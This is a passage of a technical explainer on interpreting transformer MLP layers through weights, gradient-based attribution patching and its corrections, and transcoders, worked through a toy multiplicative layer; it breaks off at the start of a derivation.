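# Explaining MLPs in transformers from their weights, from gradients and with transcoders

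## The task of explaining an MLP and where data enter

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), holds one vector for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the vector at each position independently of the others.

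Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and internal activations to work out how it computes its outputs. They have found the MLP hard to explain. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) note in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* that earlier work treated it as impossible to break into parts. Some researchers now follow gradients through the layer on chosen inputs, some train a sparse substitute for it, and some read its weights directly. These approaches need different amounts of example text, so their results may also differ in how widely they apply.

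### From the residual stream to the gated MLP

Layers in a transformer do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out normalisation steps:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

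Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token embedding plus whatever the attention parts and MLPs have added so far. We can therefore ask what one MLP contributed.

Call the MLP's input at one position $x$. The original transformer used this layer:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a).$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps $x$ to a much longer list of hidden values, the neurons. ReLU, the activation function, sets every negative value to zero. $W_2$ then maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has an input direction (its row of $W_1$) and an output direction (its column of $W_2$).

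Many current models use a gated layer instead, the gated linear unit or GLU:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = P\big((Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is an activation function. People often call $V$ the gate projection, $W$ the up projection and $P$ the down projection. The first version used the sigmoid for $\sigma$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. SwiGLU, the common choice today, uses $\mathrm{Swish}(a) = a \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$, which is close to zero for very negative $a$ and close to $a$ for large positive $a$. Each neuron's value is now the product of two projections of the same input, with $\sigma$ applied to one of them.

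Shazeer (2020, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*) tested the family in a 12-layer encoder-decoder model. A gated layer has three matrices and the ReLU layer has two, so he cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. After full pre-training, the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text, compared with 1.677 for ReLU (lower is better). He had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Dropping $\sigma$ altogether leaves a bilinear layer, the architecture that Pearce and colleagues favour.

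### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A natural first step is to ask what each neuron stands for, which works only sometimes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models. More often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it activates for several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that activates for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

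The Anthropic team's explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. If one of the three features is active with strength 1, the dot product with each direction is 1 for the active feature and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. If two features are active at that strength, the dot product for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on the same input, and it works less well when several are active together. The team trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data, for instance with five features and two dimensions, and found that sparsity leads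 the networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions of these features cannot all line up with neurons, so the neurons become polysemantic.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the features do not outnumber the neurons. Some features are also not single directions; *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) mentions recent findings of features with more complicated geometry. The pessimism about neurons may also be excessive. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations can be about as consistent in meaning as those of learned features, although its weaker activations are not.

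Still, most work of recent years has looked for features rather than neurons, and the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector $h$ from a few active features out of a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ give the strength of each feature, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Training minimises

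$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\,\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\,\big],$$

where the first term rewards an accurate copy and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The average runs over activations that the researcher has collected by running the model on a large body of text. A person or another language model then names each feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active.

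The resulting dictionary is not unique. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data with a different random seed, although frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable. A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that fit its description. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may stay off on the token "short" because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. Even a perfect dictionary of the MLP's inputs and outputs would only list which features are present on each side of the layer, without explaining how the layer computes the output features from the input features.

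### Why the activation function blocks a direct reading

If the MLP were a single matrix, a vocabulary of input and output features would nearly be enough to explain it. The effect of each input feature on each output feature would be a fixed number computed from the weights, and the effects of several input features would add up.

The activation function makes a feature's effect on a neuron depend on which other features are present. Suppose a ReLU neuron has two input features, $p$ for "this token is part of a surname" and $q$ for "this text is program code", and its value is $\max(0,\, p - 2q)$. With $q = 0$, switching $p$ from 0 to 1 raises the value by 1. With $q = 1$, the same switch does nothing, since the sum stays below zero. In a real layer, each feature reaches many neurons, and each neuron receives many features and has its own threshold.

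Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, give two reasons why activation functions make MLPs hard to explain. First, an activation function typically creates interactions of all orders, so the effect of one feature can depend on a second, on the combination of a second and a third, and so on. Second, it ties the analysis to the neurons. A plain matrix can be rewritten in any coordinates, including coordinates made of features, but ReLU and Swish act on each neuron's value separately, so a feature that is a mixture of neurons does not pass through them as a unit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the practical consequence. SAE features tend to be dense mixtures of neurons, so an analyst following a feature through even one MLP may have to account for an unworkable number of neurons and their nonlinearities.

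### The task and a toy layer

All the methods in question can be set the same problem: given an MLP and an output direction $u$, say which inputs produce that output, and how. The quantity to explain is the scalar

$$s_u(x) = u \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x),$$

the amount that the layer adds along $u$. The direction might be the one that the model's final step uses to score the token "good", in which case $s_u(x)$ measures how far this MLP directly raises or lowers the score of "good" (again leaving normalisation aside). It might equally be an SAE feature.

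The "how" is the harder half. Consider a toy layer with two inputs and one output,

$$f(n, b) = n \times b,$$

where $n$ means "a negation is present" and $b$ means "a negative word is expected". The output is the push towards a positive word.

| Negation present, $n$ | Negative word expected, $b$ | Output, $f(n, b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Naming $n$ and $b$ as the responsible inputs correctly answers the "which" question but does not yet explain the layer, because neither input does anything without the other. The toy is a much simplified version of a circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on short children's stories. In that circuit, features for negation tokens such as "not" combine with features that favour words like "bad" or "sad" to shift the prediction towards words like "good" or "safe".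 Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it shows that such circuits occur in a trained model but not that they are common.

### What to ask of an explanation

Several methods work by putting something simpler in the MLP's place, and for these there are two obvious checks. *Reconstruction* is how closely the substitute matches the MLP's output vector. If the MLP adds $(3, 4)$ at some token, a substitute that adds $(3, 3.9)$ reconstructs it well and one that adds $(0, 1)$ does not. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

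$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar y\|^2},$$

with $y$ the MLP's output, $\hat y$ the substitute's and $\bar y$ the average output. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than giving the average every time.

*Replacement* is how closely the whole model's predictions match its original ones when the substitute is in place. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after "The capital of France is". Replacement is good on that prompt if the probability is still 89% with the substitute, and poor if it drops to 40%. Dunefsky and colleagues measure replacement by the change in the model's next-token loss; others use the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

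A good score on one of the two checks is weak evidence of a good score on the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski took Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, kept only the most active neurons in the MLP and trained a linear correction on top. The result had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, the trained sparse substitutes that Dunefsky and colleagues use for tracing circuits, but a much higher FVU. They take this to mean that part of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

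Both compare outputs, which a substitute may get right while computing them differently from the model. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is whether the explanation computes the output in the same way as the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Two different algorithms return the same ordered list, so telling them apart requires looking at their intermediate steps.

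*Completeness* is how much of the layer's computation the explanation accounts for. If an MLP raises the score of "good" by 10 units on some prompt and the inputs named in the explanation account for 6, then 4 units are still unexplained. Barez and colleagues include among their completeness measures loss recovery, which compares the substitute with deleting the component outright:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstructed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

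If the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 5.0 without the MLP and 3.2 with the substitute, loss recovery is 90%. This measures only how good the substitute is. An explanation based on an excellent substitute can still be far from complete, for example if a hundred of the substitute's features are active on a prompt and the explanation mentions five.

Finally, an *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those the researcher used to build the explanation. Those inputs may cover a much narrower range than the model's training data. For example, chess notation is out of distribution for an explanation built from English web pages, even if the model was trained on a lot of chess and handles it well.

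### Where data enter

To say that a method "depends on data" is too coarse, because data can enter at three separate points. (The weights themselves are of course a product of training data. What matters here is whether the explanation needs more text on top of them.)

Data enter in *choosing the features* when the features come from an SAE or a similar tool. A concept that is rare in the SAE's training text will probably get no feature of its own, and no later step can then include it in the explanation. Directions taken from the weights, such as those the model uses to score output tokens, avoid this problem.

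*Fitting a substitute* for the layer uses another kind of data, pairs of MLP inputs and outputs. Training brings the substitute's outputs closer to the MLP's on those pairs. On other inputs, the two match only as far as the regularities the substitute learned still hold.

The last point where data enter is *scoring the connections*, when the score of a link between two features is computed by running particular inputs. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an analyst intervenes on one input and finds that a feature for Polish surnames, on the input side of the MLP, is important for activating a feature on the output side. The analyst cannot tell from this whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the output feature stays off for some inputs where the Polish feature is active. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general score but loses the information about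 any single case. An input-invariant score is computed from weights alone, so it is the same for every input.

A method can work without data at one of these points and still need them at another. For example, once a transcoder has been trained, one can compute part of the connection between two of its features from weights alone, so Dunefsky and colleagues are right to present transcoders as a route to input-invariant connections. Pearce and colleagues are also right to object that transcoders depend on a dataset, because training one requires text.

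### The claim to be tested

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg wrote in an earlier workshop paper that questions remained about the data dependency and out-of-distribution behaviour of SAE-based methods. In a later paper, Pearce and colleagues extend this criticism to the two main ways of tracing circuits through an MLP, gradient-based approximation and transcoders. They argue that both "depend on an input dataset", which may make them perform poorly out of distribution, and that both may fail to capture the MLP's nonlinear computation fully. They argue that a bilinear layer does better on all these counts, because one can rewrite it exactly as a set of interactions between features and read these from the weights.

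The dependence on data follows from how the methods work and is hardly in dispute. The other two parts are predictions, and Pearce and colleagues word them as such. The experiments in the main text of their paper are about bilinear layers, and none tests whether a transcoder or a gradient method fails on unfamiliar inputs. They acknowledge that their own method also uses data, since in deeper models they take the output directions from SAEs, which makes the choice of features depend on data. One could test the prediction about unfamiliar inputs by fitting a transcoder to English web text and running it on chess notation. The prediction would look wrong if the transcoder still matched its MLP, and right if it no longer did while an explanation read from the weights still held.

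## Tracing gradients through the MLP

Gradient-based attribution needs the least preparation of the methods that Pearce and colleagues criticise. It requires no training or changes to the model, only some example inputs and a number that measures the behaviour of interest. It then gives each component a score on those inputs. Researchers use these scores mainly to quickly estimate the results of a slower experiment called activation patching.

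### Activation patching and its estimate

Suppose we want to know which parts of a model make its verbs agree with their subjects. We choose a *clean* input, "The keys on the cabinet", which a good model continues with "are", and a *corrupted* input, "The key on the cabinet", which it continues with "is". We also choose a *metric* $m$, such as the model's raw score (logit) for "are" minus its logit for "is".

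Activation patching runs the model on the clean input but overwrites one component's activation $a$ with the value it had on the corrupted input. Everything downstream then runs as usual. The effect of the component is the change in the metric,

$$\Delta = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{corr}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where "do" marks the intervention. If overwriting the output of one MLP lowers the metric from 3 to 1, the effect of that MLP is −2. (Some researchers patch in the other direction, from clean to corrupted.)

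This is a causal test, but it requires a separate forward pass for each component. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters, and testing each connection on many prompts takes a lot of compute.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all of these effects together. Treat the metric as a function of the activation $a$, hold the rest of the input fixed, and write $\delta = a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}$. A Taylor expansion gives

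$$m(a_{\text{clean}} + \delta) = m(a_{\text{clean}}) + \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first-order term and drops the rest:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean input and store the activations and the metric.
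2. Run it on the corrupted input and store the activations.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the clean input. This is the computation that training also uses, and it yields the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation.
4. For each component, multiply the gradient by the change in activation, entry by entry, and add up the products.

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the clean input and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4, its score is $0.4 \times (-1.5) = -0.6$. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of how many components the model has.

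The choice of metric or input pair can make a score zero for reasons that have little to do with the component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) points out that the KL divergence from the unpatched model fails completely as a metric here. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum, where the gradient and therefore every score is zero. A component with the same activation on both inputs also gets a score of zero, even if the behaviour depends on it. In the agreement example, a feature for "a verb comes next" may be equally active after "keys" and "key", and neither attribution patching nor activation patching would then list it.

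### The toy layer

We can check this by hand for the layer $f(n, b) = n \times b$ from the previous section. Its gradient is $b$ with respect to $n$, and $n$ with respect to $b$.

The simplest gradient score multiplies each input by its gradient. Apart from the sign, this is attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value. At $(1, 1)$, $n$ and $b$ each score 1. Each score is correct on its own, because removing either input alone lowers the output by 1. Adding the scores gives the wrong total, 2, when the output is 1. If we patch both inputs to zero, the estimated change is −2 but the true change is −1, because removing one input already lowers the output to 0 and removing the other has no further effect.

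At $(0, 1)$ both scores are 0, because the input $n$ is zero and the gradient for $b$ is zero. Yet switching $n$ on would produce the output. An analyst who patches towards $(1, 1)$ gets the correct estimate of 1, because the gradient for $n$ is 1. But patching from $(0, 0)$ towards $(1, 1)$ gives an estimate of 0 when the true effect is 1, because both gradients are zero at $(0, 0)$.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with such flat spots by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ the inputs are $(t, t)$ and so is the gradient, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The average is

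$$\int_0^1 t \, dt = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

so each input gets one half and the scores sum to the output. But one half is not the effect of removing $n$, which is 1. No pair of scores can match the single removals, which are 1 and 1, and also sum to 1.

A more serious problem for explaining how the layer works is that a different layer, $g(n, b) = (n + b)/2$, has the same output and integrated-gradient scores at $(1, 1)$. In $g$ each input contributes by itself, whereas in $f$ neither does. To tell $f$ and $g$ apart, we need to try other input values or compute a score for the pair of inputs rather than for each one.

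### From component scores to circuits

Syed and colleagues turned attribution patching into a way of finding circuits, which they call edge attribution patching. An edge is the path by which one component's output enters another component's input. Since that input is a sum of earlier outputs, the gradient at the receiving component's input serves for all the edges that lead into it. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

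$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $L$ is the metric or its negative. The analyst keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

They tested this on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should finish a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other tasks were completing Python documentation and choosing an end year later than a start year (Greater-Than). Edge attribution patching recovered the known edges better than ACDC, an automated method that uses activation patching, on two of the three tasks. A version of ACDC did better on the other.

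Oddly, the estimates themselves were poor. On the documentation task, attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in activation patching scores and were about twice as large, judging by the slope of the fitted line. MLPs can't be the cause, because the model for that task has only attention layers. Syed and colleagues found that several of the worst errors involved edges from the token embeddings. They recommend using the gradient method first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges.

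Agreement with a known circuit is also a weak test, as Hanna and colleagues showed. They replaced every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value and measured how much of the model's performance on the task remained, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is the model on corrupted inputs. They call this measure faithfulness, but it compares only behaviour, so it is not mechanistic faithfulness in the sense defined earlier. The smallest edge-attribution circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the known IOI circuit scored 0. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than scored 0.51.

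Their remedy was to add integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the two inputs in $k = 1, \dots, 5$ steps, take the gradient at each blend, and average:

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{5}(z - z')\Big).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs. On the toy layer, these five steps give scores of magnitude 0.6 rather than 0.5, because the sum includes the clean end of the line but not the corrupted end. This difference seems to matter little in practice. Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps on three tasks, and any number above two gave circuits of similar faithfulness.

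They compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. With the task metric, the version with integrated gradients matched or beat the plain one throughout. The gap was about 0.1 on Greater-Than for small circuits and at least 0.2 on naming the country of a capital city. On subject–verb agreement, plain edge attribution found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, because it gave too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the task needs. On IOI, both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6, while circuits from real activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

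The integration may not be what helps. Hanna and colleagues found that its scores correlated better with the true effects and identified more of the top 50 or so edges, but were not consistently closer to the true effects in size. Averaging the gradients at only the clean and corrupted ends did about as well on five of the six tasks. In the toy layer, that average is exactly one half for each input, so this shortcut also gives the correct total.

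### Sparse feature circuits

An edge between two whole components reveals little about what passes along it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied the same scores to SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and kept whatever each SAE did not reconstruct as an error term. The reconstruction and the error term add up exactly to the original activation, so they could replace the activation with this sum without changing the model's output, and take gradients with respect to each feature and the error term.

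For an edge that runs into or out of an MLP, the score is a product of three factors: the gradient of the metric with respect to the later feature $d$, the gradient of $d$ with respect to the earlier feature $u$, and the change in $u$ between the two inputs,

$$\nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

When $u$ lies in the MLP's input and $d$ in its output, the middle factor is the gradient through the MLP. The gradient method uses it to find which inputs produce a given output direction, the task set in the previous section.

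Marks and colleagues report that plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore scored the features using integrated gradients with ten steps. For subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms then accounted for most of the model's performance. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes that circuits made of neurons are large.

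Circuits small enough for people to read explain less. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left and labelled those by hand. The resulting circuit is sensible, with some features detecting whether the subject is singular or plural, others detecting the start of the clause, and the rest promoting matching verb forms. Its faithfulness, however, was 0.21. Removing the error terms of the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those of the MLPs and attention layers did less harm.

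An editing experiment provides the best evidence that these scores pick out something useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They computed a circuit of 67 features on this data, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set that included male nurses and female professors, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The edit therefore worked on combinations missing from the data used to compute the circuit. This slightly weakens the worry about unfamiliar inputs, though biographies of male nurses are not very different from biographies of female ones.

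### Correcting the estimate

Attribution patching can be very inaccurate for MLPs. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared it with activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.006, so attribution patching was useless as an approximation there. Relevance patching, the method that the paper proposes, had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching.

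Relevance patching keeps the formula and the cost of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output backwards through the network and shares it out among the inputs at each layer. Each kind of layer has its own rule, and most of the rules work by treating some quantity as a constant during the backward pass:

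- Normalisation layers treat the scale they divide by as constant.
- Attention layers treat the attention weights as constant.
- An activation function such as Swish treats its sigmoid factor as constant, so the function acts like multiplication by a fixed number.
- A multiplicative gate passes back half of the ordinary gradient. Jafari and colleagues call this the half-rule.

Without the half-rule, a product passes its full value back to both factors, which is the double counting in the toy layer. With it, $n$ and $b$ each get one half at $(1, 1)$. This matches integrated gradients at the cost of a single backward pass, but the price is also the same: the estimated effect of removing $n$ alone is now −0.5, when the true effect is −1. A correlation would not reveal an error like that if it affected all components equally, since halving every score leaves the correlation unchanged. (The half-rule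 had no part in the GPT-2 result, because the MLPs in GPT-2 have no gate.)

Jafari and colleagues also rebuilt sparse feature circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, and these were about as faithful as circuits found using integrated gradients with ten steps. The gains were smaller for attention outputs than for MLPs. The method also requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture, whereas an ordinary gradient works on any model.

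A different repair restores the term that attribution patching drops. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$ with one additional backward pass, without ever building the matrix $H$. For the toy layer, moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$, the term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}-1 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = 1,$$

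which corrects the estimate from −2 to the true −1. The correction is exact because the layer is quadratic. Real networks are not, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives their error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual tasks the model completes a fact, and the corrupted input has a random token in one position.

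| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well on some tasks but barely works on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, the change in activation was so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. Integrated gradients did no better on factual recall in the smaller models where Zhang and Wang had enough compute to run it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they estimated that running it separately for each attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

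To detect bad estimates, they also suggest dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order term. In the toy case this ratio is $1/2 = 0.5$, above the 0.3 threshold at which they recommend a closer look. On Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had estimates that far off.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component rather than to the component's own nonlinearity. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Downstream error doesn't arise when the quantity to explain is $s_u(x)$, the amount that one MLP adds along one direction. The gradient then starts at that MLP's output, so the only error left is the one that the layer itself causes. The experiments above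 all measure effects on the model's final predictions, so they don't show how large that error is.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant, proposed a fix for each, and gave a way to bound the probability that some are still overlooked. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether a few real activation patching runs can correct the estimates for unmeasured components. It also cautions that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit. The toy layer is an example, since the sum of its two single scores was wrong even though each score was right.

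*Beyond Patching* (2026) looks for structure in how gradients vary across many examples of a task, without using corrupted prompts. *Weight Patching* (2026) patches weights instead of activations and uses gradients to estimate the result. For attention heads, the estimate takes a few seconds instead of hundreds or thousands, but it misses about a third of the top-ranked heads, so the paper recommends it only for a first screening.

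### Why the score is local

Even a perfect gradient describes the MLP at one input. For the ReLU layer, the matrix of gradients from input to output is

$$J(x) = W_2\, D(x)\, W_1,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is active on $x$ and a 0 for every other neuron. Within the region where the same neurons stay active, the layer really is linear and $J$ describes it exactly. Once a neuron switches on or off, $J$ changes. In a gated layer there are no such regions in general, because

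$$J(x) = P\big[\mathrm{diag}(\sigma(Vx))\,W + \mathrm{diag}(Wx \odot \sigma'(Vx))\,V\big]$$

varies continuously with $x$.

In the neuron $\max(0,\, p - 2q)$ from the previous section, $p$ stands for a surname and $q$ for program code. When $p = 1$, the neuron's gradient with respect to $p$ is 1 in ordinary prose and 0 in code. If half of an analyst's prompts are code, the average gradient is 0.5, although no single prompt has that gradient. A neuron in which surnames always had half the effect would give the same average, so the analyst can't tell from the average that the surname matters only in ordinary prose.

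The Polish-surname feature of Dunefsky and colleagues raises the same problem in a real model. A feature for English surnames is inactive on a prompt with a Polish one, so input times gradient gives it 0 regardless of the effect it would have if active. A large gradient alone would suggest that the English feature matters, but the gradient holds only while the neurons behave as they do on this prompt, and replacing the surname could change their behavior. Running prompts with English surnames would help, but the same question would remain for Welsh surnames.

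Marks and colleagues had a similar problem in their evaluation. They measured the faithfulness of their circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers tend to respond to particular tokens, and the test sentences did not necessarily contain the same tokens as the sentences used to build the circuits.

The gradient's locality matters less when the question is about a single prompt. To explain why the model predicted "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", an analyst needs to know which neurons were active on that prompt and what they did, not how the layer would have treated program code. Even a general rule for the layer would have to be evaluated at this prompt. The gradient also comes from the model's own weights, not from a substitute whose outputs could differ from the MLP's, so an analyst who moves from English prose to chess notation can simply compute it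 again.

The objection of Pearce and colleagues about unfamiliar inputs therefore applies to old scores reused on new text, and to SAE features if the analyst uses them, but much less to a newly computed gradient. Their other objection, that gradients may miss the nonlinear computation, is harder to answer because it applies even on a single familiar prompt. For example, at $(1, 1)$, integrated gradients from zero give the inputs the same scores whether the layer multiplies or averages them.

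## Training a transcoder and tracing circuits through it

Explaining an MLP with gradients requires recomputing them for every new input. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) wanted connections that stay the same across inputs, so they trained a wide, sparse layer, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLP and traced circuits through it instead. Others had proposed such a layer before but had not explored it in detail. This work is the starting point for the method, and researchers have since changed both the transcoder's architecture and how they read its weights.

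### Architecture and training

A transcoder has the same formula as an SAE:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The difference is the training target. An SAE rebuilds the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

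$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder vector $d_i$ (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The dot product of $e_i$ with the input, plus a bias, determines the feature's activation $z_i$, and the feature adds $z_i d_i$ to the output. A neuron in a ReLU MLP works the same way, but an MLP has fewer neurons and many of them are active at once. Each MLP in Pythia-410M has 4,096 neurons. The transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues examined most closely in that model has 32,768 features, about 44 of which are active on an average token.

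They trained their transcoders on 60 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. One training run on a single GPU took from 30 minutes for GPT-2 small to 3.5 hours for Pythia-1.4B. Each MLP needs its own transcoder.

### The toy layer as a transcoder

For the layer $f(n, b) = n \times b$, one feature is enough. Its encoder vector is $(1, 1)$, its bias is $-1$ and its decoder is 1, so $\mathrm{TC}(n, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(n + b - 1)$.

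| $n$ | $b$ | $n + b - 1$ | Transcoder | Layer, $n \times b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights show that each input raises the sum by 1, but that the bias prevents either input from activating the feature alone. Integrated gradients at $(1, 1)$ could not show this. For the averaging layer $g(n, b) = (n + b)/2$, a transcoder could use $\mathrm{ReLU}(n + b)$ with a decoder of one half and no bias, and each input would then have an effect by itself. An analyst can therefore tell the two layers apart from their transcoders if they read the bias as well as the encoder vector.

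The match does not extend to other values. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the layer outputs 0.25 and the transcoder outputs 0, because the layer multiplies its inputs while the transcoder thresholds their sum.

### From one feature to another

Suppose a feature $j$ in a later layer's transcoder is active on some token. We want to know how much a feature $i$ in an earlier layer's transcoder contributed to it at the same token. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the answer as follows:

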